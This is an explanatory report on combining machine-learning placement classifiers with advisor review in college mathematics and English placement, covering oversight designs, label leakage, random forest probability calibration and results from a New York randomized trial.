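# Human oversight of machine-learning course placement in higher education

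## How colleges place students and where a classifier can enter

Course placement decides which level of course a new college student starts in, most often in mathematics or English. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, it matters most at community colleges, which are two-year public colleges that admit nearly anyone who applies and so sort their students after admission. *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) cites an estimate that colleges judge about 40% of these students underprepared for college-level work. The share is higher in Texas, where more than 60% of the students who enrolled in a community college in fall 2023 fell short in mathematics, reading or writing, according to *Placement Matters*, MDRC's report on a placement trial in the state.

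For a long time, colleges placed students in courses by test score alone. A classifier can now do some or all of that work. It is a model trained on data from past students that assigns a new student to a category, usually with a probability. A college that adopts one has to decide what role its advisors will then have, which depends on what they already do.

### From application to registration

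Ruth, a fictional student whose path through placement is typical, left high school two years ago with a grade point average (GPA) of 3.3 and applies to a community college. She is admitted without difficulty, but before she can register for mathematics she must take a placement test unless she is exempt, as students with high SAT scores are at some colleges. The most widely used test is ACCUPLACER, a multiple-choice exam from the College Board that adjusts its questions to the student's answers.

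To place her using her test result, a college needs a cut score, the score at which a student moves from one course level to the next. The New York colleges in Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez's *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (2024) each chose their own. Elsewhere the state plays a role. Education Commission of the States' *50-State Comparison* (2025) counts at least 38 states with a state or systemwide policy on assessment and placement. A single test can also have several cut scores.

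Suppose Ruth scores 52 and the cut score for college-level mathematics is 55. The people who chose 55, possibly years ago, made the decision, and software applies it to her without anyone considering her case. Because ACCUPLACER produces scores at once, students often learn their placement as soon as they finish. At other colleges, testing staff hand the student a printout or tell them the result. This speed complicates human review, since an advisor must either hold back the notice or reverse a placement the student has already seen.

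A registration block then keeps Ruth out of the college-level course unless she completes the remedial course below it or makes a special appeal to the college. The college recommends the remedial course but does not require her to take it, and Litschwartz and colleagues report that many students enroll in no mathematics or English at all after they get their results.

Somewhere between the notice and registration, Ruth meets an advisor. On paper, an advisor at a test-only college explains the result and helps her choose a schedule. In practice some advisors do more than that. Cullinan, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Readiness*, ran focus groups at eight community colleges that were trying out new placement rules, and heard of several kinds of quiet adjustment:

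- Advisors at one college changed recommendations when instructors asked them to.
- Some at another went back to the old measures when they noticed students misreporting which high school courses they had taken.
- At a college where advisors feared that the support courses would run out of seats, they sometimes moved up a student who had As and Bs in English and mathematics but a low overall GPA.

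These were departures from a study protocol, so they are weak evidence of how often advisors override a placement in ordinary years. But they show that some advisors use discretion even when the rules do not allow it.

That discretion is uneven. *Minnesota State Course Placement Practices Review* (Vandal, Hunkerstorm and colleagues, 2024) found that advising was inconsistent across public colleges in Minnesota and that placement practices were often complicated and hard for outsiders to follow. Many faculty and advisors also doubted that high school GPA, at the standards then in use, was a good measure for placement.

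At some colleges, Ruth would decide for herself. Under guided self-placement, a student answers questions about her preparation or confidence, may talk to an advisor, and then picks the course. Three of the eight colleges that Cullinan and colleagues worked with already used some version of this method.

### Remedial courses and the two ways to misplace a student

Remedial courses, which colleges usually call developmental, teach material that students are expected to know before they take the college-level course. Their credits typically do not count toward a degree. The sequence of remedial courses can be long. FutureEd's *Getting College Remediation Reform to the Finish Line* gives the example of Portland Community College in Oregon, which offers six mathematics courses below college level.

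Many colleges now also offer corequisites, in which students go straight into the college-level course and take a support course alongside it. *Multiple Measures Assessment and Corequisite Courses* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Plancarte, 2023) reports that 77% of public two-year colleges offered corequisites in mathematics, up from 28% in 2016. Most colleges also kept some traditional remedial courses. So Ruth may start in a remedial course, in the college-level course with support, or in the college-level course alone. The examples below use only the first and last options.

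Underplacement means starting a student below a course she would have passed. A student underplaced in remedial mathematics pays tuition for a course that doesn't count toward her degree, and she reaches college mathematics at least a term late, if she reaches it at all. In Minnesota, Vandal and colleagues found that students who took remedial courses were less likely to complete college-level mathematics and English in their first year, return for a second year, or graduate within six years. That comparison can't isolate the effect of placement, because students placed in remedial courses already differed from the rest.

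Studies that compare students just above and just below a cut score give better evidence of how starting in a lower course affects students. The Community College Research Center (CCRC) at Columbia University's Teachers College summarizes these causal studies as showing that starting lower reduces course completion and credits earned. Bergman and colleagues read the literature as more mixed, with several analyses finding no effect. Neither summary gives much reason to think that a student near the cut score gains from doing so.

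Overplacement is the opposite error, starting a student in a course she fails. She gets a failing grade, loses the tuition for that course and often loses some confidence. Overplacement is common even where students get support. *Next-Generation Developmental Education Reform* (Brown and Bickerstaff, 2026) cites figures from California for fall 2022, when 46% of corequisite mathematics students and 53% of corequisite English students completed a college-level course in the subject within one term. A failing grade doesn't show whether the others would have done better by starting lower.

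Overplacement is also easier to notice than underplacement. An instructor can see an overplaced student struggling in class, but when an underplaced student passes the remedial course, perhaps easily, no record shows that she would have passed the harder one. Instructors can therefore complain about overplacement much more easily than about underplacement.

### Why single tests lost credit

Doubts about the tests grew around 2012, when working papers by Judith Scott-Clayton and by Clive Belfield and Peter Crosta compared placement scores with students' later results and found that the scores were poor predictors of who would pass. Bergman and colleagues also found this in the records of the colleges they studied. Among students who had entered the college-level course directly, placement scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed English, and roughly 10% in mathematics.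 High school grades typically explained a further 10% in both subjects, a real improvement that still left most of the variation unexplained.

The usual remedy is multiple measures assessment, which places students using high school grades and other records as well as, or instead of, a test. In the simpler of its two main forms, a student has to meet only one of several criteria. Under the rules Dallas College adopted for the study by Cullinan and colleagues, for example, a student could enter college-level mathematics with four years of high school mathematics or a GPA above 2.75, whatever her test score. The other form, where a classifier fits most naturally, uses a weighted formula to combine the measures into one number.

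In the best national count, a 2023 survey, Litschwartz and colleagues found that 73% of public two-year colleges used some indicator of high school performance in placement, compared with 37% for English and 41% for mathematics in 2016. The survey covered 99 colleges, so the 73% could be off by eight or nine percentage points in either direction, and most of the data came from published policies and catalogs. The survey is also getting old, but Brown and Bickerstaff still relied on it in May 2026. State policy shows a similar pattern, with at least 33 states or systems allowing multiple measures, according to the Education Commission of the States. But CAPR, the research partnership behind the 2023 survey, has warned that some colleges may return to standardized tests.

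### What a classifier takes in and gives out

A placement classifier uses a few facts about a student. In the New York experiment, these were mainly placement test scores, high school GPA, years since high school, and whether the student held a standard diploma or an equivalency certificate. Grades were the hardest to obtain because some of the colleges stored transcripts only as images, so the data had to be entered by hand. Vandal and colleagues found that Minnesota's colleges also often lacked timely access to GPAs.

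Other models use far more information about students. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh, 2023) covers 62 papers proposing algorithms for colleges, for purposes from admissions to grade prediction. In 27 of these papers, the algorithms used at least one protected attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, whereas the New York formulas used none.

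The model returns a probability. In New York, this was the estimated chance that a student would earn a C or better in her first college-level course in the subject. If the model returns 0.64 for Ruth, it estimates that 64% of students with records like hers would succeed. The college needs a threshold to turn that estimate into a placement. Bergman and colleagues use 0.6 as an example, with students at or above it placed in the college-level course and those below it in the remedial one. Ruth would be placed in the college-level course.

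The threshold serves the same purpose as the cut score, but it applies to a student's predicted chance of passing instead of a test score. Lowering it lets more students into the college-level course, including some who are less likely to pass. Before the experiment began, the researchers gave each college a spreadsheet showing, for a range of thresholds, how many students would get in and how many of those would pass. In one made-up example, the existing test put 30% of students into college-level mathematics and half of them passed. A threshold of 45% would admit 40% of students, and 60% of those would pass. (The pass rate is higher than the threshold because most admitted students have a better than 45% chance of passing.) Faculty then chose the thresholds, so people still decided how much risk of failure to accept. They generally chose thresholds that kept pass rates where they had been.

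### Three designs

In *Multi-Method Analysis of Mathematics Placement Assessments*, a study of one university's placement test, Allagan, Singleton and colleagues (2025) suggested three ways to combine a classifier with human judgment. The names used for these below follow theirs.

In the confirmatory design, the existing rule places the student, and the classifier only flags cases where its result differs. Ruth's score of 52 is below the cutoff of 55, so the rule puts her in the remedial course. The classifier's output of 0.64 would put her in the college-level course. Because the placements differ, her case goes to a reviewer, who sees both. If she had scored 58, the placements would have matched and no one would have reviewed her case.

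In the hybrid design, an advisor decides with the student. They consider both the 52 and the 64%, but neither number determines the placement. Every student has this conversation, so the design doesn't need a trigger for it.

In the algorithm-primary design, the college uses the classifier's placement by default and no longer uses the old cut score. A person reviews a case only when the classifier's confidence is below a set threshold, for which Allagan and colleagues suggest 70%. The classifier favors the college-level course for Ruth with only 64% confidence, so her case goes to an advisor. At 82%, she would have gone into the course without anyone reading her file.

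This last design uses one threshold, 0.6, to choose the course and another, 70% confidence, to determine whether a person checks that choice. Because the only possible outcomes are passing and failing, confidence is low when a student's chance of passing is between 30% and 70%. A student with a 20% chance of passing is a high-confidence case, since the model gives her an 80% chance of failing.

| Design | Who or what decides by default | What brings in a person | What the person sees |
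|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | The cut score | A mismatch between rule and classifier | Both placements |
| Hybrid | The advisor, with the student | Nothing; a person is always involved | Test score and probability |
| Algorithm-primary | The classifier | Confidence below the set level, such as 70% | The proposed placement and its low confidence |

The last column is partly reconstructed, because Allagan and colleagues describe all three designs in a single sentence and specify what is available to the advisor only for the hybrid. For the other two, the table lists the minimum a reviewer would need.

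The designs fit the general terms for AI oversight only loosely. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes an active part in decisions, from a human "on the loop", who supervises an automated system and intervenes when something looks wrong. The hybrid design clearly has a human in the loop, and the algorithm-primary design is close to having one on the loop. The confirmatory design fits neither term very well, because the automated part is an old cut score and the classifier acts as a check on it.

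No trial has compared the three designs for placement. Allagan and colleagues used past test results, so they did not try any of the designs on incoming students, and they had no data on how the students later did in their courses. The New York experiment is closest to the algorithm-primary design, but it had no referral step, so its formulas placed doubtful cases as well as confident ones. Most of the evidence on the advisor's role therefore comes from other settings, such as advising programs and essay scoring.

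## What a placement classifier learns and what its probability means

In each of the three designs, a person at some point sees a classifier's output. The meaning of that output depends on the label, which is the recorded fact about each past student that the classifier learns to predict. A college could use the course each student started in, their grade in that course, or whether they went on to the next one. The software accepts any of these labels, and the output looks much the same on an advisor's screen. Allagan and colleagues chose a label that makes their designs much less useful than they sound.

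### Forty answers and two cut scores

Allagan and colleagues analyzed the records of 198 students who took a mathematics placement test at a regional public university between summer 2022 and fall 2024. Students who score 55% or less on the 40-question test start in College Algebra, those who score above 55% and up to 70% start in Precalculus, and those who score above 70% start in Calculus I. A student therefore needs at least 23 right answers for Precalculus and at least 29 for Calculus I.

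The researchers gave four kinds of classifier the 40 answers, each marked right or wrong, and trained them to name the student's course. They tested the classifiers by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the students into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until every group has had its turn as the test. A random forest, which combines the output of many decision trees, named the right course for 97.5% of students. Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors, reached 96.0%. A support vector machine, which looks for boundaries between the groups, reached 91.4%, and a neural network 77.8%. (Guessing College Algebra for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time.)

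Largely because of this result, Allagan and colleagues proposed using the forest in the three designs.

### A label computed from the score

Allagan and colleagues labeled each student with a course by adding up the student's right answers on the test and applying two cut scores, 22 and 28. They then gave the classifiers the same 40 answers, so counting the right answers and comparing the total with the cut scores would reproduce every label. The forest did not receive the total, so it had to learn a substitute for counting, using data from about 158 students at a time.

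Because the labels come from the university's cut-score rule, the rule is 100% accurate on them, as the paper acknowledges. Any prediction that differs from the rule therefore counts as an error. The forest's 2.5% error rate means that it failed to copy the rule for about 5 of 198 students.

Allagan and colleagues instead attribute the shortfall to uncertainty about students near the cut scores, where a small measurement error could change the placement. A student with 22 right answers might indeed get 23 on another day, but the labels don't include that uncertainty. In this data, 22 right answers always lead to the same course, and a model that had learned to count right answers would make no errors.

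The forest relied heavily on Question 6, which asked students to interpret a graph. Only 1 of the 118 College Algebra students answered it correctly, while all 80 students in the two higher courses did, so that question alone puts 197 of the 198 students on the right side of the lower cut score. When the researchers shuffled the answers to it among students, the forest's accuracy fell to about 84%. This result shows that Question 6 closely tracks the total test score, which includes that question. It doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that reading graphs is a gateway skill for calculus, though that may be true.

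Machine-learning researchers call the general problem leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the inputs. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* deliberately demonstrates it with a model that separates children with leg pain from those without. The model got a perfect score of 1.000 on a standard measure of separation when its inputs included a variable for the site of the pain, which had "no pain" as one of its values. The highest defensible score was about 0.96. The same article cites Kapoor and Narayanan, who counted 294 papers in 17 fields affected by leakage. The placement study is a more extreme case, because its inputs fully determine the label.

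Its counts are also inconsistent. One table has 124 students in College Algebra, 53 in Precalculus and 21 in Calculus I, but the calculation for Question 6 and a later table have 118, 59 and 21. This may be because six students scored exactly 55% and some of the calculations put them in Precalculus. If so, the uncertainty about the rule affects more students than the forest misclassified.

A similar slip affects the paper's main policy suggestion, to lower the College Algebra cutoff from 55% to 42.5%. The suggestion comes from a clustering method, which groups students with similar answers and scores without using their placements. When set to find two groups, the method put the 84 students who scored 42.5% or less in one and the remaining 114 in the other. Allagan and colleagues say that about 30% of the sample scored between 42.5% and 55%, but only 34 students did, or 17% (40, or 20%, by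 the other count). The 30% seems to be these students' share of the upper group.

Even with the right percentage, the clusters would be weak grounds for moving a cut score. They show which students answered alike. Determining whether someone who scores 50% would pass Precalculus requires grades from that course, which the researchers did not have.

### What changes when the label is a grade

The New York formulas learned from course grades instead, counting a C or better as success. A classifier trained on this kind of label can correctly place students whom the cut score would misplace.

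Colleges can often build such a label from records they already hold. *Detecting Concepts Crucial for Success in Mathematics Courses* (Harper and Reddy, 2013) linked University of Illinois placement data on 182 items and skills to students' final grades in courses from college algebra to multivariable calculus. Some skills that were advanced for one course were basic for a later one, which is a reason to predict success in a specific course rather than general readiness for college mathematics.

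Grades are imperfect labels too. Someone has to decide whether a withdrawal counts as a failure, and one instructor might give a C where another would give a D. Grades also exist only for students who were able to take the course, a problem known as selective labels.

A model that predicts grades will also look less accurate than one that reproduces a cut score. In *Predicting Grades*, Meier, Xu and colleagues (2015) tried to predict whether students would do well or poorly in a course. After the fourth week, using results from the course itself, their method made predictions for 85% of students and was right about 76% of those. The result is old and comes from a different task, so it isn't a target for placement models, but it gives some sense of how much harder it is to predict a grade. A college that compared two products by accuracy alone could easily buy the one that only copies its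 existing rule.

If Ruth got 21 answers right on the 40-question test, she would score 52.5% and the rule would put her in College Algebra. A forest might give 64% for Precalculus.

In the confirmatory design, the mismatch sends her case to a reviewer. If the forest learned from score-based labels, the reviewer can settle the matter by checking her score against the cut score. The forest has failed to reproduce the score rule, and moving Ruth up because of that would be a mistake. Such flags probably pick out students who are near a cut score or have unusual patterns of answers, but a college can list everyone within two questions of a cut score without a classifier, and the training data can't show whether an unusual pattern predicts how a student will do in the course. If the forest learned from grades, the flag means that most students with records like Ruth's have earned at least a C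 in Precalculus, which is evidence the reviewer did not have before.

In the hybrid design, the advisor sees 52.5% and 64% side by side and will probably read the 64% as Ruth's chance of passing. If the labels are based on scores, the 64% is an estimate of the chance that she scored between 55% and 70%, and the advisor can already see that she didn't. The advisor and Ruth can usefully discuss the 64% only if the labels are based on grades.

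In the algorithm-primary design, Ruth's case goes to a person because 64% is below the 70% threshold. With score-based labels, low confidence means that the forest doesn't clearly place her on one side of a cut score, which a calculation could settle without an advisor. High confidence is more worrying because it means only that a student's score is clearly in one range, so someone likely to fail the course could be placed in it at 95% confidence without review. With grade-based labels, low confidence means that similar students passed and failed in comparable numbers. An advisor who learns that Ruth works 30 hours a week, or has been reviewing algebra all summer, may then be able to improve on the estimate.

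### From tree votes to a percentage

When the label is based on grades, the classifier's probability refers to the right outcome, but its value can still be wrong. How a random forest calculates the probability helps explain why.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a student, such as whether her high school GPA was above 3.0 and whether she left school more than two years ago. Each route through the questions ends in a leaf, which holds the past students with the same answers. If 9 of the 12 students in Ruth's leaf earned a C or better, that tree gives her a 75% chance of doing the same. A forest consists of hundreds of these trees. The trees differ because the software builds each one from a random resample of the past students and considers only a random selection of the available facts when choosing each question. Allagan and colleagues used 200 trees with at most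 ten questions on any route.

A forest commonly combines its trees in one of two ways. In the first, each tree votes for the outcome it rates more likely, and the forest's probability for an outcome is its share of the votes. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 trees out of 500 voting yes, which becomes a probability of 80%. The second way is to average the trees' percentages. Scikit-learn, a widely used software library, uses this method, according to its *Ensembles* documentation.

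Counting the trees' votes instead of averaging their percentages rarely changes which outcome is predicted. *Optimized Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026) reports that rounding every tree's percentage to a plain vote loses almost no information. But it can change the stated confidence when leaves hold a mixture of outcomes. Suppose four trees give Ruth chances of passing of 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%. Three of the four vote that she will pass, so the vote share is 75%, but the average is 60%. With a threshold of 70%, voting places her automatically and averaging sends her to an advisor. Allagan and colleagues describe majority voting, but the names of their settings match those in scikit-learn, which averages. A college that adopts their threshold should find out whether it applies to the vote share or the average.

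Neither number is necessarily a probability in the everyday sense. In *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, Olson and Wyner (2018) point out that the share of votes "need not have anything to do with a class probability". They created 1,000 artificial cases with 50 facts about each. Only one fact mattered, and it set the true chance of a positive outcome at either 30% or 70%. They trained one forest that considered a single randomly chosen fact at each question, and its probabilities bunched around 50%. A second forest considered 30 facts at a time, and its probabilities centered on the true 30% and 70%. Yet both forests had an error rate of about 30%, the lowest possible for this data.

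This can happen because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. A forest that gives a student a 51% chance when the real chance is 70% still predicts the more likely outcome. If a college used the first forest with a 70% confidence threshold, it would refer almost every student, and it could not have predicted that from the accuracy figure.

Forests also tend not to predict probabilities near 0 or 100%. A forest outputs zero only if every tree does, and when a student's real chance is close to zero, any tree that errs can only err upward. The reverse happens near 100%. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* shows a forest whose predictions peak around 20% and 90% and are very rarely close to 0 or 100%.

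The opposite error is also possible. Trees with too many questions end in leaves with very few students, and these leaves produce extreme percentages by chance. In *Random Forest Calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) found that forests with default settings gave overly extreme probabilities when two groups overlapped heavily and the model had only a few facts. They consider such heavy overlap rare in practice. Placement may be an exception, because the New York formulas used only a handful of facts, and students with similar scores and grades often get different results.

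Researchers check these probabilities more often in medicine, and their results vary considerably. A common measure is the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out by the right amount and above 1 when they are too close together. *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* reports a slope of 1.05 for a forest and 1.58 for two competing models. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* covers patients who survived cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital care. There, the forest's predictions were too close together, with a slope of 1.36, while logistic regression, the standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes, had a slope of 1.00.

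The differences can be large for individuals. Yusufujiang and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the same 6,087 patients to detect blood clots in the leg. The models were similarly good at ranking patients by risk, but for one patient the forest gave a 3% chance of a clot and logistic regression gave 36%. A student could likewise get very different predicted chances from two placement models that appear equally good.

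### Checking the probabilities against grades

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that about 70 of every 100 students given a 70% chance earn a C or better. A college can check this by building a reliability table from students the model was not trained on, such as a later year's intake. The college sorts these students into bands by predicted chance, then compares each band's average prediction with the share who earned a C or better.

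The table below uses made-up data for 400 students who took the college-level course. Its last column gives the range in which the success rate would fall about 95% of the time if the model were calibrated.

| Predicted chance | Students | Average prediction | Earned C or better | Range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 50 | 32% | 22% | 19–45% |
| 40–59% | 110 | 51% | 49% | 42–60% |
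| 60–79% | 160 | 70% | 77% | 63–77% |
| 80% and above | 80 | 85% | 94% | 77–93% |

The ranges are wide because chance has a large effect in small groups. Suppose only 20 students had predictions near 70%. If the model were perfectly calibrated, 14 of them would succeed on average. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so a 95% range extends about 20 points either way, from 10 to 18 successes. A college that saw 11 successes might conclude that its model was badly overconfident, and one that saw 17 might conclude that it was underconfident, even if both used the same well-calibrated model. Narrowing the range to 10 points either way takes about 80 students with predictions near 70%, and narrowing it to 5 points takes more than 300.

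Only the bottom row of the table falls outside its range, and only slightly. But students with low predictions did worse than predicted and students with high predictions did better, as one would expect from a forest that bunches its predictions toward the middle.

Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between predictions and results, giving more weight to bands with more students. Here it is about 6 points. It is a poor basis for choosing between models when data is scarce. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an experiment in which a perfectly calibrated model could have a higher calibration error than a mediocre one when there were few cases.

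A sample of 100 students may be too small to check whether a placement classifier's probabilities are well calibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* reports a simulation that drew 100 calibration curves for a perfectly calibrated model, each from a sample of 100 people, and the curves varied widely. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 cases of the outcome being predicted, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* quotes a rule of at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each, but found sample sizes from simulations more reliable than rules of thumb.

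These guidelines come from medicine, but the same arithmetic applies to course placement. If 30% of students in a course earn below a C, a college needs about 330 students to observe 100 such results. The university that Allagan and colleagues studied had 198 test takers over seven terms, and only 21 of them qualified for Calculus I. Even with every student's grade, the university could not have learned much about whether a 70% probability for Calculus was accurate.

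Calibration also has limits that more data won't remove. If 60% of all students pass, a model that gives everyone 60% is perfectly calibrated but useless for placement. A calibrated probability also describes a group of students. As *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) notes, a calibrated model may give 70% to both an easy case and a hard one, so an advisor can't tell from calibration alone which predictions to trust.

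### Correcting the numbers

When a reliability table shows a consistent pattern of error, a college can recalibrate. It keeps the classifier and adds a second, much simpler model that converts each raw output into a corrected probability. The most common version, sigmoid or Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Fitted to the four rows of the table above, the curve is roughly

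p = 1 / (1 + exp(3.6 − 7f)),

where f is the forest's output and p is the corrected probability. An output of 32% becomes about 20%, and 85% becomes about 91%.

If Ruth's 64% came from this forest, it would become 71%. That would move her above the 70% confidence threshold, even though nothing about her or the forest had changed. In the algorithm-primary design, she would then go into the college-level course without seeing an advisor. Any threshold that a college sets before it checks calibration is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

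An alternative, isotonic regression, replaces the smooth curve with a staircase of any shape that never goes down. It can correct more irregular patterns of error, but it is also more likely to fit noise. scikit-learn's guide suggests using it only with more than about 1,000 cases. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) found that sigmoid scaling did better for boosted trees with fewer than about 2,000 cases. Few colleges have that many recent students in one course, so most that recalibrate should probably start with the sigmoid.

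The correction also needs data that the forest did not train on, because a forest predicts more accurately for students in its training data. A small college may not want to set aside a few hundred records for this, and with a random forest it does not need to. Each tree's resample leaves out about a third of the students, so the college can predict each student's result using only the trees that were not trained on her record. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite earlier work in which these "out-of-bag" predictions generally worked better for calibration than a separate calibration set.

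Correction may also be unnecessary. Across 30 real datasets, Shaker and Hüllermeier found that a forest with carefully chosen settings, such as the maximum depth of its trees, often matched or beat the best recalibration methods. For a college with little data, it makes sense to tune the forest before trying to recalibrate it.

Neither step can fix a score-based label. If a college uses such labels to recalibrate a forest like the one Allagan and colleagues built, it gets a better-calibrated estimate of which score range a student is in, but it already knows that range.

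A good overall table can also hide errors that cancel out. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which concerns a different kind of model, describes a case where the pooled results looked close to perfect, but the model was underconfident by 5 points on one type of question and overconfident by 22 on another. A placement model could likewise underestimate the chances of students who come straight from high school and overestimate those of students who have been away for ten years. Separate tables for such groups would reveal this, but each would cover fewer students, and some of the groups a college most wants to check will have only 20 students near 70%.

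## What trials found when a prediction and a placement test disagreed

Even a well-calibrated formula may not help students. To test whether using it improves their results, a college has to place some students by formula and others by the old rule, then compare the two groups. Seven community colleges in the State University of New York system did this with students entering between 2016 and 2018, in an experiment reported by Bergman and colleagues. Five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin later ran a similar trial. Neither trial included an advisor's review of individual placements, so they didn't directly test human oversight. Their results are still relevant to what a reviewer should do when the test and the prediction point to different courses.

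### The New York experiment

The experiment covered 12,544 students who had to take a placement test. As each student finished, software randomly assigned them to be placed by either the college's usual test-score rule or the new formula. Students and instructors did not know which method was used. The researchers could work out both placements for every student, so they could later identify those whose two placements differed.

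Each formula was a linear regression, which is much simpler than a random forest. It multiplies each fact about a student by a weight and adds up the results. In one typical mathematics formula, each extra point of high school GPA on a 100-point scale added 3 percentage points to the predicted chance of a C or better. Each point on the algebra test added 0.4, each year since high school added 2, and having an equivalency certificate instead of a diploma subtracted 19. The researchers also fitted nonlinear models, but the testing software could not run them, and their placements near the cut points were similar to those of the linear formulas.

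Faculty used their judgment to set the thresholds, or cut points, before the experiment began, and software then applied them to everyone. Faculty disagreed widely on where to set them. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023) lists cut points from 26% to 73% in mathematics and from 45% to 67% in English. A student with a 50% chance of passing mathematics would have started in the college-level course at three of the five colleges that tested a mathematics formula, and in a remedial course at the other two.

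Bergman and colleagues report that the formula changed 23% of mathematics placements and 55% of English placements. In mathematics, it moved 15% of students up and 8% down. In English, it moved 49% up and 6% down. The mathematics figures are shares of everyone in the formula group, including students who took no mathematics test. Among the 5,226 who took one, the formula changed 28% of placements.

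The effects in the first term were much larger in English, where faculty had generally chosen cut points that let in many more students.

| First-term outcome | Test-score group | Change under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level mathematics | 37.6% | +6.6 points |
| Enrolled in it | 28.0% | +2.6 points |
| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 points |
| Placed in college-level English | 49.1% | +32.2 points |
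| Enrolled in it | 47.1% | +13.6 points |
| Passed it | 29.2% | +7.0 points |

For every 100 students who took the English test, the formula placed 32 more of them in college-level English, and 7 more passed the course that term. The effect shrinks at each step from placement to passing because many students put off the subject and some of those who enroll fail.

Students in the formula group also attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits than students in the test-score group, who attempted 3.5 on average. They earned about half a college credit more, though the evidence for that gain is weak. Among students whom the colleges placed in both subjects, the gain was 1.3 credits and the evidence was clearer. Students in the formula group earned 63% of the college credits they attempted, about the same as the 64% in the test-score group.

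The formula group's advantage shrank as students in the test-score group finished their remedial courses. Kopko and colleagues followed the students for nine terms, and the formula group's lead in completing college-level English fell from 6.6 percentage points in the first term to 2.1 in the ninth. In mathematics, the lead was no longer distinguishable from chance after the first term.

When the formula and the placement test disagreed, the formula was clearly better at predicting who would pass the college-level course. The most direct evidence comes from students who qualified for that course under only one of the two systems. Among those who started in it, students who qualified only under the formula earned 61% of the first-term mathematics credits they attempted, compared with 44% for students who qualified only by test score. In English, the figures were 62% and 50%. With later terms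 included, the formula group was ahead by 10 points in mathematics and 12 in English.

### Groups and costs

The formulas used no protected characteristics, but they affected groups differently. The share of women placed in college-level mathematics rose by 13.9 percentage points, while the share of men barely changed. The share placed in college-level English rose more for Black students (38.6 points) than for white students (29.6). In mathematics, the share rose less for Hispanic students (3.4) than for white students (10.6). All three differences remained statistically significant after Bergman and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. So did a larger fall in remedial credits among students with Pell Grants, which are federal grants for low-income students.

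Pass rates within each group stayed close to what they had been. Placement had become more equal between groups, but after nine terms Kopko and colleagues found no sign that the gaps in completing college-level courses had narrowed or widened.

Bergman and colleagues estimate that the formula cost colleges about $140 more per student than testing alone, partly because transcripts were entered by hand. Students saved about $150 each by taking fewer remedial credits. Kopko and colleagues later estimated an extra cost to colleges of $70 and a saving to students of $80. In both analyses the total cost to society fell, but colleges pay for the formula and lose tuition from remedial courses.

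Administrators asked whether they could recover some of the money by dropping the test. In English, leaving out test scores would have changed only 5% to 8% of the formula's placements. The test still made a difference in mathematics, where leaving out scores would have changed 18% of placements.

### The students missing from the records

The colleges built their formulas from past students who had gone straight into the college-level course. Nearly all of these students had scored above the cut score, which created a selective labels problem when the colleges used the formulas to make predictions for students who had not.

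In a made-up example, 70% of students who score above an English cutoff and have a high school GPA over 3.0 pass the college-level course, compared with 60% of the others above the cutoff. A formula trained on these students will add 10 percentage points to the predicted pass rate for a GPA over 3.0. GPA matters much more below the cutoff, where 65% of students with a GPA over 3.0 would pass if the college let them take the course, compared with 30% of the rest.

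The college has never let these students into the college-level course, so the formula extrapolates from other students' results and predicts, say, 55% and 45% for the two groups. With a threshold of 60%, both groups go to the remedial course. That is a mistake for the students with good GPAs, but the college can't detect it from its records, because none of these students gets a grade in the college-level course that term. More data of the same kind won't help, and neither will a reliability table that includes only students who met the cut score.

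If an advisor overrides the placement of a few low scorers because they seem unusually determined, those students' grades enter the records but may make other low scorers look better prepared than they are.

The experiment offered a way to measure the problem because about half of the students who qualified under the formula but not the test, chosen at random, went into the college-level course. At one of the seven colleges, 99% of students in English and 93% in mathematics would have qualified under at least one of the two systems, so the researchers could observe a random sample from nearly the whole range of students.

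The researchers fitted one model only to students whom the test alone would have admitted, as a college normally has to, and another without that restriction. They compared the models' errors on students whose data had not been used to fit either one. They used mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of passing and the result, where passing counts as 1 and failing as 0.

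| | Model from test-admitted students only | Model without that restriction | Correlation between their predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Mathematics | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

In English, the model built on the usual records did considerably worse than giving every student a 50% chance, which produces an error of exactly 0.25. In mathematics, the missing students made almost no difference. The made-up example follows the English result, where high school GPA carried less weight among students above the cut score than among those below it.

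These figures come from one college and, in English, about 900 students, so another college can't assume that its own mathematics formula is safe. None of the models was very accurate, either. Their error of 0.22 or 0.23 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from predicting a 50% chance for every student.

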